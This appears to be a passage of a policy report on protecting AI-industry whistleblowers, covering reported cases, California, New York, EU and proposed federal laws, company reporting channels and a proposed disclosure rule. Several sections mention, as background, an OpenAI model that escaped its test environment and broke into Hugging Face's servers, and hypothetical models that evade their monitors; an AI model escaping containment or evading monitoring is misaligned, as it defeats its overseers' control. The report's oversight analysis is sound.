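| Aschenbrenner, 2023–24 | Internal report | Reported; any effect on security is disputed |
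| Beiermeister, by January 2026 | Internal report | Reported; OpenAI later postponed the product for other stated reasons |
| Two OpenAI employees, 2026 | Internal report | Reported; executives put speed first |
| Jones, 2023–24 | Internal, then external report | Product changed in part |
| SEC complaint, 2024 | External report | Believed by some senators |
| "Right to Warn" letter, 2024 | External report to the public | Believed, but by people with little power over the models |
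| Kokotajlo, 2024 | Public warning on leaving | Contracts changed, but no known change to the models |
| Coxon, 2026 | Public warning on leaving | Believed by some lawmakers |
| Wang, Korbak and Balesni, 2026 | Public warning after dismissal | OpenAI says it agrees and has the power to act |

The internal reports reached people who could have changed the product, but those people mostly did not accept them. The audience for the public warnings was more receptive but had no authority over the models. Jones is the exception, and a journalist could repeat his tests in an afternoon. The drug company insiders had a regulator that could both check their evidence and seize the product, but none of the AI insiders did.

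The table cannot show that internal reports usually fail, because the successful ones rarely become public.

AIWI's finding that all its named cases affected the company looks more hopeful. But AIWI did not draw those cases at random, which is a bigger problem than their small number (fewer than 16). If 15 randomly drawn cases had all shown an effect, the true rate would very probably be above 80%.

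But the cases were not randomly selected, and AIWI counted public scrutiny as an effect. Most of the cases in the table would meet that standard, because journalists or legislators questioned the company about them. If an effect has to be a change to the product that worried the insider, only Jones's case clearly qualifies, though Beiermeister's might.

Even when a company changed course, an insider's concerns may not have been the reason. OpenAI might have postponed adult mode without Beiermeister, and it would probably have let in outside evaluators after the Hugging Face break-in even if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. The exit contracts are the strongest evidence that speaking out had an effect, since OpenAI had used them for years and dropped the threat to equity within a week of the Vox article. That change reduced the financial risk for later employees who spoke out, but it did not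 make any model safer by itself.

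## Laws that protect AI staff

Many laws protect workers who report that their employer has broken the law, but a dangerous AI model may not break any law. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) discuss the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's servers. They conclude that it is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body.

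Legislation usually lags behind new technology. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, give the example of Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999 whose legality was uncertain at first. By the time courts had ruled on it, other sites were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal position until 2005. An employee who could report only legal violations would have had to guess in 1999 how courts would later rule.

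Lawmakers can close this gap by protecting reports of danger whether or not anyone has broken a rule, or by requiring developers to control certain dangers, so that ignoring one becomes a violation. New York's whistleblower law takes the first approach, the European Union mostly takes the second, and California combines them.

### California

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report a problem to a government agency, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a federal, state or local law or regulation. If the employer punishes the employee within 90 days of the report, the law presumes retaliation unless the employer can show otherwise.

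SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI, took effect in January 2026 and also protects some reports of danger. It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It protects only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of a testing team would qualify, but a recruiter who saw an alarming test result probably would not. Earlier drafts also covered contractors and unpaid advisers.

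The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute to the incident by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. Employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or fix the problem.

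Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the employee on the investigation every month and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except those a report accuses. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports the state receives, which will give outsiders their first official count.

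SB 53 may also protect a wider group of employees by requiring large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It also bars all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks. If a company skips a test that its framework promises, an employee can report a violation of state law without having to show that 50 people might die. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation, including recruiters.

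### New York and the European Union

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects employees who report an employer's practice that they reasonably believe poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. The law sets no minimum number of deaths. It also covers former employees and individual independent contractors. They may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually make a good-faith effort to notify the employer before going to a public body. They can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious or they reasonably expect the employer to destroy evidence. Illinois also protects reports of danger, but many frontier AI researchers work in California.

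The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Since 2 August 2026 these have included breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive covers employees, contractors, volunteers, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers. They need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, and they may report directly to an authority. An employer that then harms them must prove that it had another justification.

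The directive still does not cover a danger that breaches no EU rule. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include losing control of a model. The directive also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. An employee who thinks a developer is ignoring a serious risk that a model will escape can therefore probably describe it as a breach.

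The European AI Office, which supervises these developers, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025, more than eight months before the protection began. People who work with a developer can use it to send encrypted, anonymous reports and answer follow-up questions. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but would struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California.

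### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The most important federal proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S.1792 in the Senate and H.R.3460 in the House. The Senate bill's official record, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, led by Senator Chuck Grassley, who introduced the bill on 15 May 2025. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. But Legisletter's tracking page *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, shows no action since the referral.

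*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) reviews the bill for two groups that want Congress to pass a stronger version. The table lists the bill's main clauses and the proposed changes.

| Subject | What the bill provides | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the report | Violations of federal law involving AI, or failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security | Protect reports of the danger however the company responded, and add violations of state AI laws |
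| Who may report | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Add anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement |
| Recipient | Regulators, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to act | Add the public, under certain conditions |
| Proof | The report was a contributing factor in the punishment | Presume retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days |
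| Remedies | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation including legal costs | Count company shares as pay, and fine the company |
| Deadline | Six years from the retaliation, or three from discovering the relevant facts if later, up to ten years in all | None |
| Contracts | No contract can waive these rights or force disputes into private arbitration | Also forbid contracts that discourage reports |

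The bill separately protects reports of security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model or the methods behind it, according to Bullock and Arnold. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board was about this kind of weakness.

The proposal on shares could make a large difference to back pay. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in shares. Double back pay for a year would be about $1.1 million with the shares included, but about $557,000 if a court left them out. Courts have not settled how to treat shares that an employee has not yet fully earned, so a potential whistleblower cannot know in advance which figure applies.

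The bill also does little for employees on work visas. A worker on an H-1B visa, which depends on an employer's sponsorship, usually has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. Back pay awarded several years later would not solve that problem. Gitau and colleagues suggest letting such workers stay and work for up to two years, renewable while their complaint is pending, if they can credibly show that retaliation put their status at risk.

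### The defence bill and other proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists their amendment among more than 230 that senators submitted that day. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", leaving it available for a later vote.

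The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version of the defence bill eight days before Grassley and Coons proposed their amendment. In early December, the committee released a negotiated text based on that version and the one the House passed in July (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). The amendment could therefore become law through this bill only if the negotiators added it. No federal proposal to protect AI whistleblowers had become law by early December 2026.

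Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a 269-page draft of a broader bill in June 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Section 113 of the draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), would protect reports to regulators, law enforcement, Congress and supervisors. It also refers to the disclosures that federal employees may make, which seems to give AI staff the same protection for reporting a substantial and specific danger. A separate section covers the "federalization" of state laws on AI model development. Whistleblower groups oppose federal laws that would override state ones, because whistleblowers could lose existing protections.

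Other proposals would affect whistleblowers indirectly. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing AI models to that bill after the Hugging Face break-in. If containment became a legal duty, an employee who warned that a test environment was insecure could be reporting a violation. A House subcommittee also proposed a system for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. According to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, the proposal included protected disclosures but left other details vague. The system would cover the military's use of AI, so it would do little for someone testing an unreleased commercial model.

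### One evaluator under five laws

Suppose a frontier developer hires an outside firm to test a new model. One of the firm's evaluators comes to believe the model could escape its test environment. She has convincing test results but no evidence that anyone has broken a law. She tells her manager, who does nothing. She then tells a government agency and finally a journalist, and the firm dismisses her.

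The table shows whether each law would protect each report, assuming that she works in the place where the law applies.

| Law | Manager | Agency | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| California, SB 53 | No | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| EU directive and AI Act | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach | Only under certain conditions |
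| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Unclear | Probably, against her own firm | No |

SB 53 does not protect her because she works for the testing firm, not the developer. If she did the same job as an employee of the developer, the law would protect her first two reports, provided that she had reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe and the agency she reported to was the attorney general or a federal authority. Section 1102.5 covers employees of the testing firm, but it protects reports of legal violations, and she has none to report.

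New York's law protects reports about the employer's own practices, but the danger here comes mainly from the developer's model. She could argue that her firm's own practices include running the model in an insecure environment. She would have a stronger case if the developer had hired her directly as an independent contractor.

The federal bill may not protect her report to the manager, because it covers a failure to respond to a danger and the developer may not have had a chance to respond yet. Her report to the agency is more likely to be protected if the developer learned of the problem and ignored it. But Gitau and colleagues read the bill as protecting her only from her own firm, so she might have no claim against the developer if it demanded that the firm take her off the project. The EU directive is better here because it also protects a whistleblower's employer, so the developer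 could not lawfully cancel the firm's contract as punishment for her report.

The result in California could change if she read the developer's published framework and found that the developer had promised to check whether models could escape but had not done so. She could then report a violation of SB 53, and Section 1102.5 would probably protect her first two reports, even though the model would be no more dangerous than before.

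### How serious must the danger be?

The best argument for SB 53's high threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is that researchers at a frontier developer constantly disagree about risk. If every worry about a model counted as a protected disclosure, managers would find it hard to overrule or fire anyone on a safety team without facing a lawsuit. The threshold also limits the law to the disasters it was meant to prevent.

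An evaluator can rarely predict how many people a new kind of failure will hurt. The employees who warned OpenAI about poor monitoring might have foreseen a break-in without having reason to expect a billion dollars in damage. A report that a model will certainly injure 40 people would also fall below the legal threshold, while a report of a small but material risk of injuring 51 could meet it.

The federal standard of a substantial and specific danger seems better. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have applied it to federal employees for decades without requiring a catastrophe. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude highly speculative fears about the future.

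The bill's requirement that the company failed to "appropriately respond" is harder to defend. Gitau and colleagues object that no comparable federal law has this requirement, and that a company could cite almost any response, however superficial, as a defence. The employee would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate, not proof, which reduces the problem. Supporters could also say that a company already fixing a problem should not have to deal with a government inquiry too. Still, junior staff often cannot see how senior managers have responded, while an agency could ask those managers.

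### Outside evaluators

Developers increasingly let outside groups examine their models, and these evaluators may learn that a company has hidden a bad result or designed a test to make a model look safer. Gitau and colleagues note that some evaluators work under unpaid partnerships, so they are neither employees nor contractors of the developer. Congress and the Supreme Court have addressed similar gaps in whistleblower protection. In 2013 Congress protected the employees of federal contractors and subcontractors. The Supreme Court extended Sarbanes-Oxley to the staff of listed companies' contractors in *Lawson*.

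A developer might have good reasons to replace a testing firm, such as slow or careless work. If ending the partnership could lead to a lawsuit, the developer may let in evaluators less often while access remains voluntary. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring outside audits, as the Obernolte and Trahan draft would for large developers. Even without such a requirement, a law could protect individual evaluators from dismissal and blacklisting without guaranteeing their firm another contract.

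### Telling a journalist

None of the American laws in the table would protect the evaluator for talking to a journalist. Supporters of this limit can argue that a false alarm does more damage in a newspaper than in a confidential report, and that journalists may publish details that help a competitor or a criminal.

Publicity has sometimes worked quickly, as it did with OpenAI's exit contracts. An agency may also lack the power or staff to act, as happened with OSHA in David Lochridge's case.

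As a compromise, the EU directive protects people who disclose a breach publicly if they have already reported it to an authority and seen no appropriate action within the time limit, usually three months. It also protects them if they reasonably believe that the public is in imminent or obvious danger, that an authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach, or that reporting to one would lead to retaliation. Gitau and colleagues propose similar conditions for the United States, excluding classified information.

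Their conditions for failed reports and imminent danger are the easiest to justify. Their proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that official channels would be futile is riskier. After the dismissals at OpenAI, many employees could honestly say they expected an internal report to fail, and they could then go to the press before anyone had a chance to fix the problem. Congress could limit this exception to people who have reason to distrust both the company and the government agency.

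### Trade secrets and national security

AI companies have legitimate secrets. A stolen model could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor or help a foreign government carry out cyberattacks. Bullock and Arnold warn that too broad a whistleblower law could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors without punishment. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed by a Texas congressman in the U.S. House of Representatives in June 2026, would have the Defense Department write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on reducing threats from insiders.

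The federal whistleblower bill largely avoids this danger because it protects only reports made to the government or inside the company. It could even improve security, since it covers warnings that a company is protecting its models badly. But a whistleblower and a spy may do some of the same things, such as copying files or secretly contacting outsiders, which is partly why the dismissals at OpenAI are so hard to judge.

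A secure government channel would more clearly distinguish whistleblowing from stealing trade secrets. Government staff with security clearances could receive sensitive files, and the law could specify what employees may copy and where to send it. Employees who used the channel would have a good defence, which would not cover sending a model's design to a competitor.

### A reward office for AI

The bill would compensate people for retaliation but would not reward them for information. Beri and Baker's proposed AI whistleblower office could pay such rewards, which could make up for the shares that staff at frontier developers stand to lose. The office could also hire people who understand reports about a model's behaviour.

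The main objection is that rewards like the SEC's are a share of the penalties collected, and SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. At the SEC's rates of 10% to 30%, a whistleblower whose tip led to the maximum penalty for one violation would receive $100,000 to $300,000. The higher figure is little more than half a year's pay for the median Anthropic engineer. If the SEC's threshold also applied, the whistleblower would receive nothing, because the SEC pays rewards only when penalties exceed $1 million.

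Larger penalties would allow larger awards. Under the Obernolte and Trahan draft, a large developer that broke certain audit rules could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. A 90-day violation could bring a penalty of up to $90 million, and at the SEC's rates of 10 to 30 percent, the award for that amount would be $9 million to $27 million. An employee might then have a reason to delay reporting, because the award would grow each day the violation continued. An office that grants awards could discourage this by reducing them for unreasonable delay, as the SEC can.

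Neither penalty would help the evaluator in the example, who has found a danger but no violation. An AI office could pay for such a warning from its own budget if the information led a developer to fix a serious problem. The office's experts would then have to judge how serious the problem had been, and developers would have to report their changes to the office.

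## Reporting channels at AI developers

Most employees tell someone at work before they contact an agency, so the company usually gets the first chance to fix a problem. SB 53 requires large developers to give some staff an anonymous channel, but it leaves most of the design to the companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies detailed enough for outsiders to compare.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

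OpenAI published its first whistleblowing policy in October 2024, a few months after the press exposed its exit contracts. The current version is OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy, covering only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. The table's account of Anthropic's whistleblowing policy comes from AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025).

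| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else providing services | Employees and directors, and apparently outside research partners |
| About what | Misconduct, and any risk of harm from OpenAI's technology | Suspected breaches of the RSP |
| To whom | Managers or the compliance team, which runs a hotline; for misconduct, also HR, lawyers or security staff | The Responsible Scaling Officer |
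| Anonymous reports | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes, through software from NAVEX |
| If a leader is accused | No separate route | The president receives reports about the officer |
| Checks on the system | None promised | Monitoring, with internal and external reviews |

Anthropic handles other misconduct under unpublished policies. Its *Voluntary Commitments* also lists an emergency alert system and a forum where staff can suggest safety improvements.

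OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. If an employee reports that someone has broken the law or a company policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest, appoints an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. If the employee reports that a model is unsafe or that monitoring is weak, the compliance team asks experts whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the new deadlines, but in OpenAI's text they apply only to reports of misconduct.

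One reasonable argument for the lighter process is that researchers often disagree about risk in good faith, and a formal investigation would treat colleagues as suspects. But the review checks who made the decision, and even a well-informed executive can make a dangerous one. Two OpenAI employees told executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face break-in. If they had used this channel, the compliance team could have closed the matter once it confirmed that the executives knew about the problem and had chosen to go ahead.

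OpenAI protects anyone who reasonably believes there is a problem. It counts isolating people or reducing their responsibilities as retaliation, but not "honest feedback or performance management", so a manager could defend a hostile review as honest feedback. Employees have no right to appeal the outcome. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version has no such ban, although OpenAI says it cannot get the hotline data that would identify these reporters.

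OpenAI's staff may report to any government authority without telling the company first. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic also described protection for external reports in its answers to a survey by a non-profit that grades AI companies. OpenAI's permission covers journalists only under the limited conditions in EU law. Staff have spoken to journalists anyway, and *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources.

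It is unclear whether an employee could enforce these promises in court. AIWI points out that an internal policy doesn't create legal rights unless the company clearly says so, and that American technology companies usually employ people at will. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap for reports that a company has broken its published safety framework.

### Companies that publish less

AIWI ranks companies by how much they reveal about their whistleblowing policies. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and forbids retaliation. At Level 1, it publishes the whole policy, including who can report, who investigates and how to appeal. At Level 2, it also publishes evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and whether staff trust the channel.

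The levels measure only openness, so a company with a bad public policy ranks above one with a good secret policy. In December 2025, AIWI placed OpenAI and Anthropic at Level 1 and found that Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral had published nothing or only fragments. No major AI company had reached Level 2. Anthropic came closest, having informally given METR some information about how staff used its reporting system.

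Some of the other developers have internal policies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Google DeepMind pointed to Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies cover whistleblowing. xAI said in the institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that its policy was private because it applied only to its own employees. That is a weak reason for secrecy, since job applicants would want to know how the company treats people who raise concerns, and reporting procedures rarely contain trade secrets.

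AIWI campaigns for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It also contributed to the Future of Life Institute's research on the subject, so the two are not independent sources. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. AIWI did not name the company.

### Do staff know and trust their channels?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, reports that many did not know about their company's reporting system or did not understand it. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected that using them would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing.

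These accounts show that some staff distrust their companies' reporting channels, but not how many. AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower group are probably more worried than their colleagues. AIWI has since designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at six companies. It includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer, which could keep out impostors, but the most worried employees may still be the most likely to respond.

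AIWI also warns that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. How strongly this counts against internal channels depends on what share of all whistleblowers start there. If 95% do, internal reporters are no more likely than others to suffer retaliation, but if 75% do, which was the share among people the SEC had rewarded by 2021, they are about six times as likely. Some of that difference would arise because an employer can't punish a report to the SEC that it doesn't know about.

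### Who should receive a report

Reports should go to someone whose pay and reputation do not depend on launching the product. The evidence for this is fairly strong. In Schmolke and Utikal's experiment, authorities who profited from the offence punished it much less than unaffected authorities did. The stakes were tiny, but the researchers assigned the roles, so the financial interest probably caused the difference. OceanGate had the same problem, since Lochridge's report on the hull went to the chief executive, whose company depended on the hull.

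OpenAI's compliance team is formally outside the product chain of command, but AIWI notes that the company does not explain how independent the team is from its lawyers and executives. In December 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer. He could understand a technical warning much better than most compliance officers, but he might have to judge a decision he had helped make. A company could get both expertise and independence by having a compliance officer receive the report and consult a researcher from a different project.

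The evidence for a route to the board is weaker. Tyler Shultz took his concerns to his grandfather, a Theranos director, and Ed Pierson wrote to Boeing's board, but neither got what he asked for. Boards may have acted on other warnings that never became public. A board is more likely to help if it has its own technical adviser and the power to stop a launch. At OpenAI, the compliance team can refer a concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee, but the policy gives employees no direct route to the committee. Letting employees write to the committee after the compliance team closes a review would also give them a way to appeal.

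### Anonymity, deadlines and investigations

An anonymous channel should let investigators ask the sender questions, because a note that reads only "the tests were faked" gives them little to check. In the Hamburg experiment, combining anonymity with immunity increased true reports but increased false ones even more. The researchers changed both conditions together, so the result is only moderate support for anonymity. Anonymity also does little to protect someone who has already complained to a manager, and most of the advice-line callers who used a hotline had already done so. If only three people ran a test, a manager may be able to guess which of them reported a problem with it. OpenAI should therefore restore its explicit ban on trying to find out who made a report.

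Requiring written replies by a deadline would prevent cases like Couto's at Bayer, where a compliance query went unanswered. The evidence for this requirement is weak. It consists mainly of individual cases and surveys in which employees say they care whether a report will have an effect, and no experiment has compared channels with and without deadlines. But a deadline places little burden on a company. The reply should state what the company decided, who decided it and why, because otherwise the company could meet almost any deadline by writing that it is still looking into the matter.

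When a report accuses a senior leader, the board should appoint an investigator from outside the company. Valukas's inquiry at GM showed how much an outside investigator can find with full access to staff and documents, although GM hired him itself and critics thought he was too kind to its managers. The case for outside investigators rests on examples like this and on the conflict of interest that internal investigators face, not on a comparison of the two groups' results. Anthropic sends complaints about its Responsible Scaling Officer to its president, who is also a co-founder. This keeps the officer from investigating himself but leaves the job to one of his closest colleagues.

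### Equity, contractors and published results

Of these choices, protecting employees' shares has the best causal evidence, although it is indirect. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers complained more about safety when losing a job cost them less, though the size of the effect could be very different for AI researchers with millions of dollars in shares. Kokotajlo's case shows that the threat to equity was real but did not silence everyone. OpenAI's current policy does not mention equity. A company could promise that no report will affect vested shares or access to share sales, and could set aside the unvested shares of an employee dismissed after reporting until the dispute ends.

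Contractors often test models and label dangerous material, so they may see problems that employees miss. OceanGate's contractor passed on customers' worries about the bang in the hull, and the company sent her home. The evidence that contractors notice what employees miss consists of cases like hers. OpenAI's policy covers contractors, but they are supposed to take a concern to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI's employees or is an emergency. A small testing firm may hesitate to give its largest customer bad news about its own work, so contractors should be able to use the hotline for any concern.

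Publishing the number and outcomes of reports would help outsiders judge whether a channel works. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published whistleblowing statistics. The study of NAVEX's hotlines only weakly supports publication, because it did not test whether publishing the figures helps. A low count is hard to interpret by itself, so companies should publish it alongside the results of an anonymous staff survey. A developer that receives only a few reports could give the details to an outside reviewer instead, since publishing them might identify the reporters.

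### Internal audit and outside reviewers

A company can look for problems without waiting for someone to report them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) proposes a team that checks how well a developer manages its risks and reports to the board instead of the chief executive. Such teams are common in banks. At an AI company, the auditors could sit in on discussions of test results, check whether researchers had skipped any tests, and tell the board how much it could trust what executives told it. An audit of Uber's test drives could have found the problems Robbie Miller described in his e-mail without his having to report them.

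Schuett also suggests that internal auditors could receive whistleblowers' reports. The auditors would be independent of the product's managers, and the information would stay inside the company, which matters if spreading it would be dangerous. He acknowledges that internal auditors don't typically receive such reports, that few people understand both auditing and AI, and that executives often find informal ways to influence auditors.

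Outside reviewers are harder for executives to influence, although they too may want the company to hire them again. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers who could check whether a developer follows its own framework. The big accounting firms have experience of compliance work but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR understand the technology but have little compliance experience. The paper suggests combining the two. Even a good compliance review can show only that a developer ran the tests it promised, and those may not be the right tests.

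Staff sometimes tell reviewers things they have not told senior managers, but they may also hold back, for much the same reasons that they avoid hotlines. They may fear retaliation or expect nothing to change. If they own shares, a bad finding could cost them money. They may not know whether a confidentiality agreement lets them answer, or may worry that their answers will become evidence in a lawsuit against the company. CBS News reported that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns.

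Employees may suspect that internal auditors will talk to executives, so the board should control the auditors' pay and dismissal. With outside reviewers, employees' more immediate worry is breaking a confidentiality rule, so the company should tell staff in writing what they can discuss. Homewood and colleagues recommend private interviews and anonymous surveys for outside reviews, and internal auditors could use these too. Auditors and reviewers could also ask everyone on a team the same questions and request all the records of a test, so that managers can't easily trace a finding to one person.

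Homewood and colleagues also suggest bonuses for compliance. These could backfire if a reviewer's verdict determines who gets paid, because the whole team would have a reason to hide its failures.

### Talking to outsiders without exposing the model

The hardest problem is letting staff speak to outside evaluators without making it easy to steal a model. According to Koch, Sam Altman said in September 2026 that giving evaluators "employee-like access" was a great idea. The same month, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which AI companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator. But the permission to report externally in OpenAI's policy does not cover talking to evaluators such as METR, because they are not government authorities. The policy also lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" and the use of unapproved communication channels as misconduct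 that colleagues should report.

Employees therefore need to know which disclosures are authorised. OpenAI's summary of the policy (OpenAI, 2026) separates raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. This distinction is sensible but hard to apply, because a warning about a model often includes confidential information. For example, a finding that a new model can evade its monitors is a safety concern, but competitors would also like to know it.

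Giving outside reviewers access to company files creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused through third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest vetting reviewers, recording which files they open and letting them read the most sensitive documents only in a secure room. These precautions cover what the company shows reviewers, but not what an employee should say if a reviewer calls.

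A workable rule could sort information into three categories and name the recipients in advance. These would be specific people at the company's outside evaluators, on the board's safety committee and at the relevant government agencies. All employees and contractors would have the list.

| Category | Examples | How staff could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety facts | Tests run or skipped, results, incidents, who made a decision and when | With any listed recipient, without asking permission |
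| Sensitive evidence | Test records, dangerous outputs, security flaws that nobody has fixed | In a secure room, or through an agency's secure channel |
| Core secrets | Model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), training code, passwords | Not under this rule; the recipient would ask the company for access |

Employees would not have to tell a manager about these conversations. The evaluator would keep a record of what they disclosed, and the company could see it only if an independent arbitrator agreed that there was evidence of a leak. The company could not discipline anyone for sharing information in the first category with a listed recipient, or move information to a stricter category after someone had shared it. The rule would add to employees' legal rights, so it could not restrict what the law already allows them to tell an agency.

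Suppose a tester discovers that the monitoring software was off during 30 of the 200 test runs of an unreleased model. Her manager says the repair must wait until after the launch. She reports the problem to the compliance team, which replies that the responsible executives know about it. Under the rule, she could then tell a listed evaluator which runs had no monitoring, who decided to continue and why she thought this was dangerous, all of which are safety facts.

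The evaluator would want to check the tester's account, so the two could read the records of the 30 runs in the secure room. If the evaluator asked how the model's agents coordinate their work, the answer might reveal part of the design, so the tester would decline and the evaluator would ask the company instead. If the tester's manager later accused her of leaking, the evaluator's record could show that she had stayed within the rule. The same record would support the company if she had sent the evaluator the training code.

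The rule works less well if the company ignores the evaluator, who cannot stop the launch. The evaluator's contract would therefore need to let it report serious safety findings to the board and to a government agency. The evaluator might still hesitate, because the company controls its access to future models. The individual tester therefore also needs to be able to contact the agency herself, and the company must not be able to remove the agency from the list.

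Companies might also try to label too much information as core secrets, so this third category should be a short, fixed list, with everything else in the first two. Evaluators would then see some commercially valuable facts, such as a poor test score or a planned launch date. They would have to keep these confidential, and a leak could still cost the company money. That risk seems acceptable for information that could reveal a danger, but it would be much harder to justify for the model itself, which a company cannot get back once someone has copied it.
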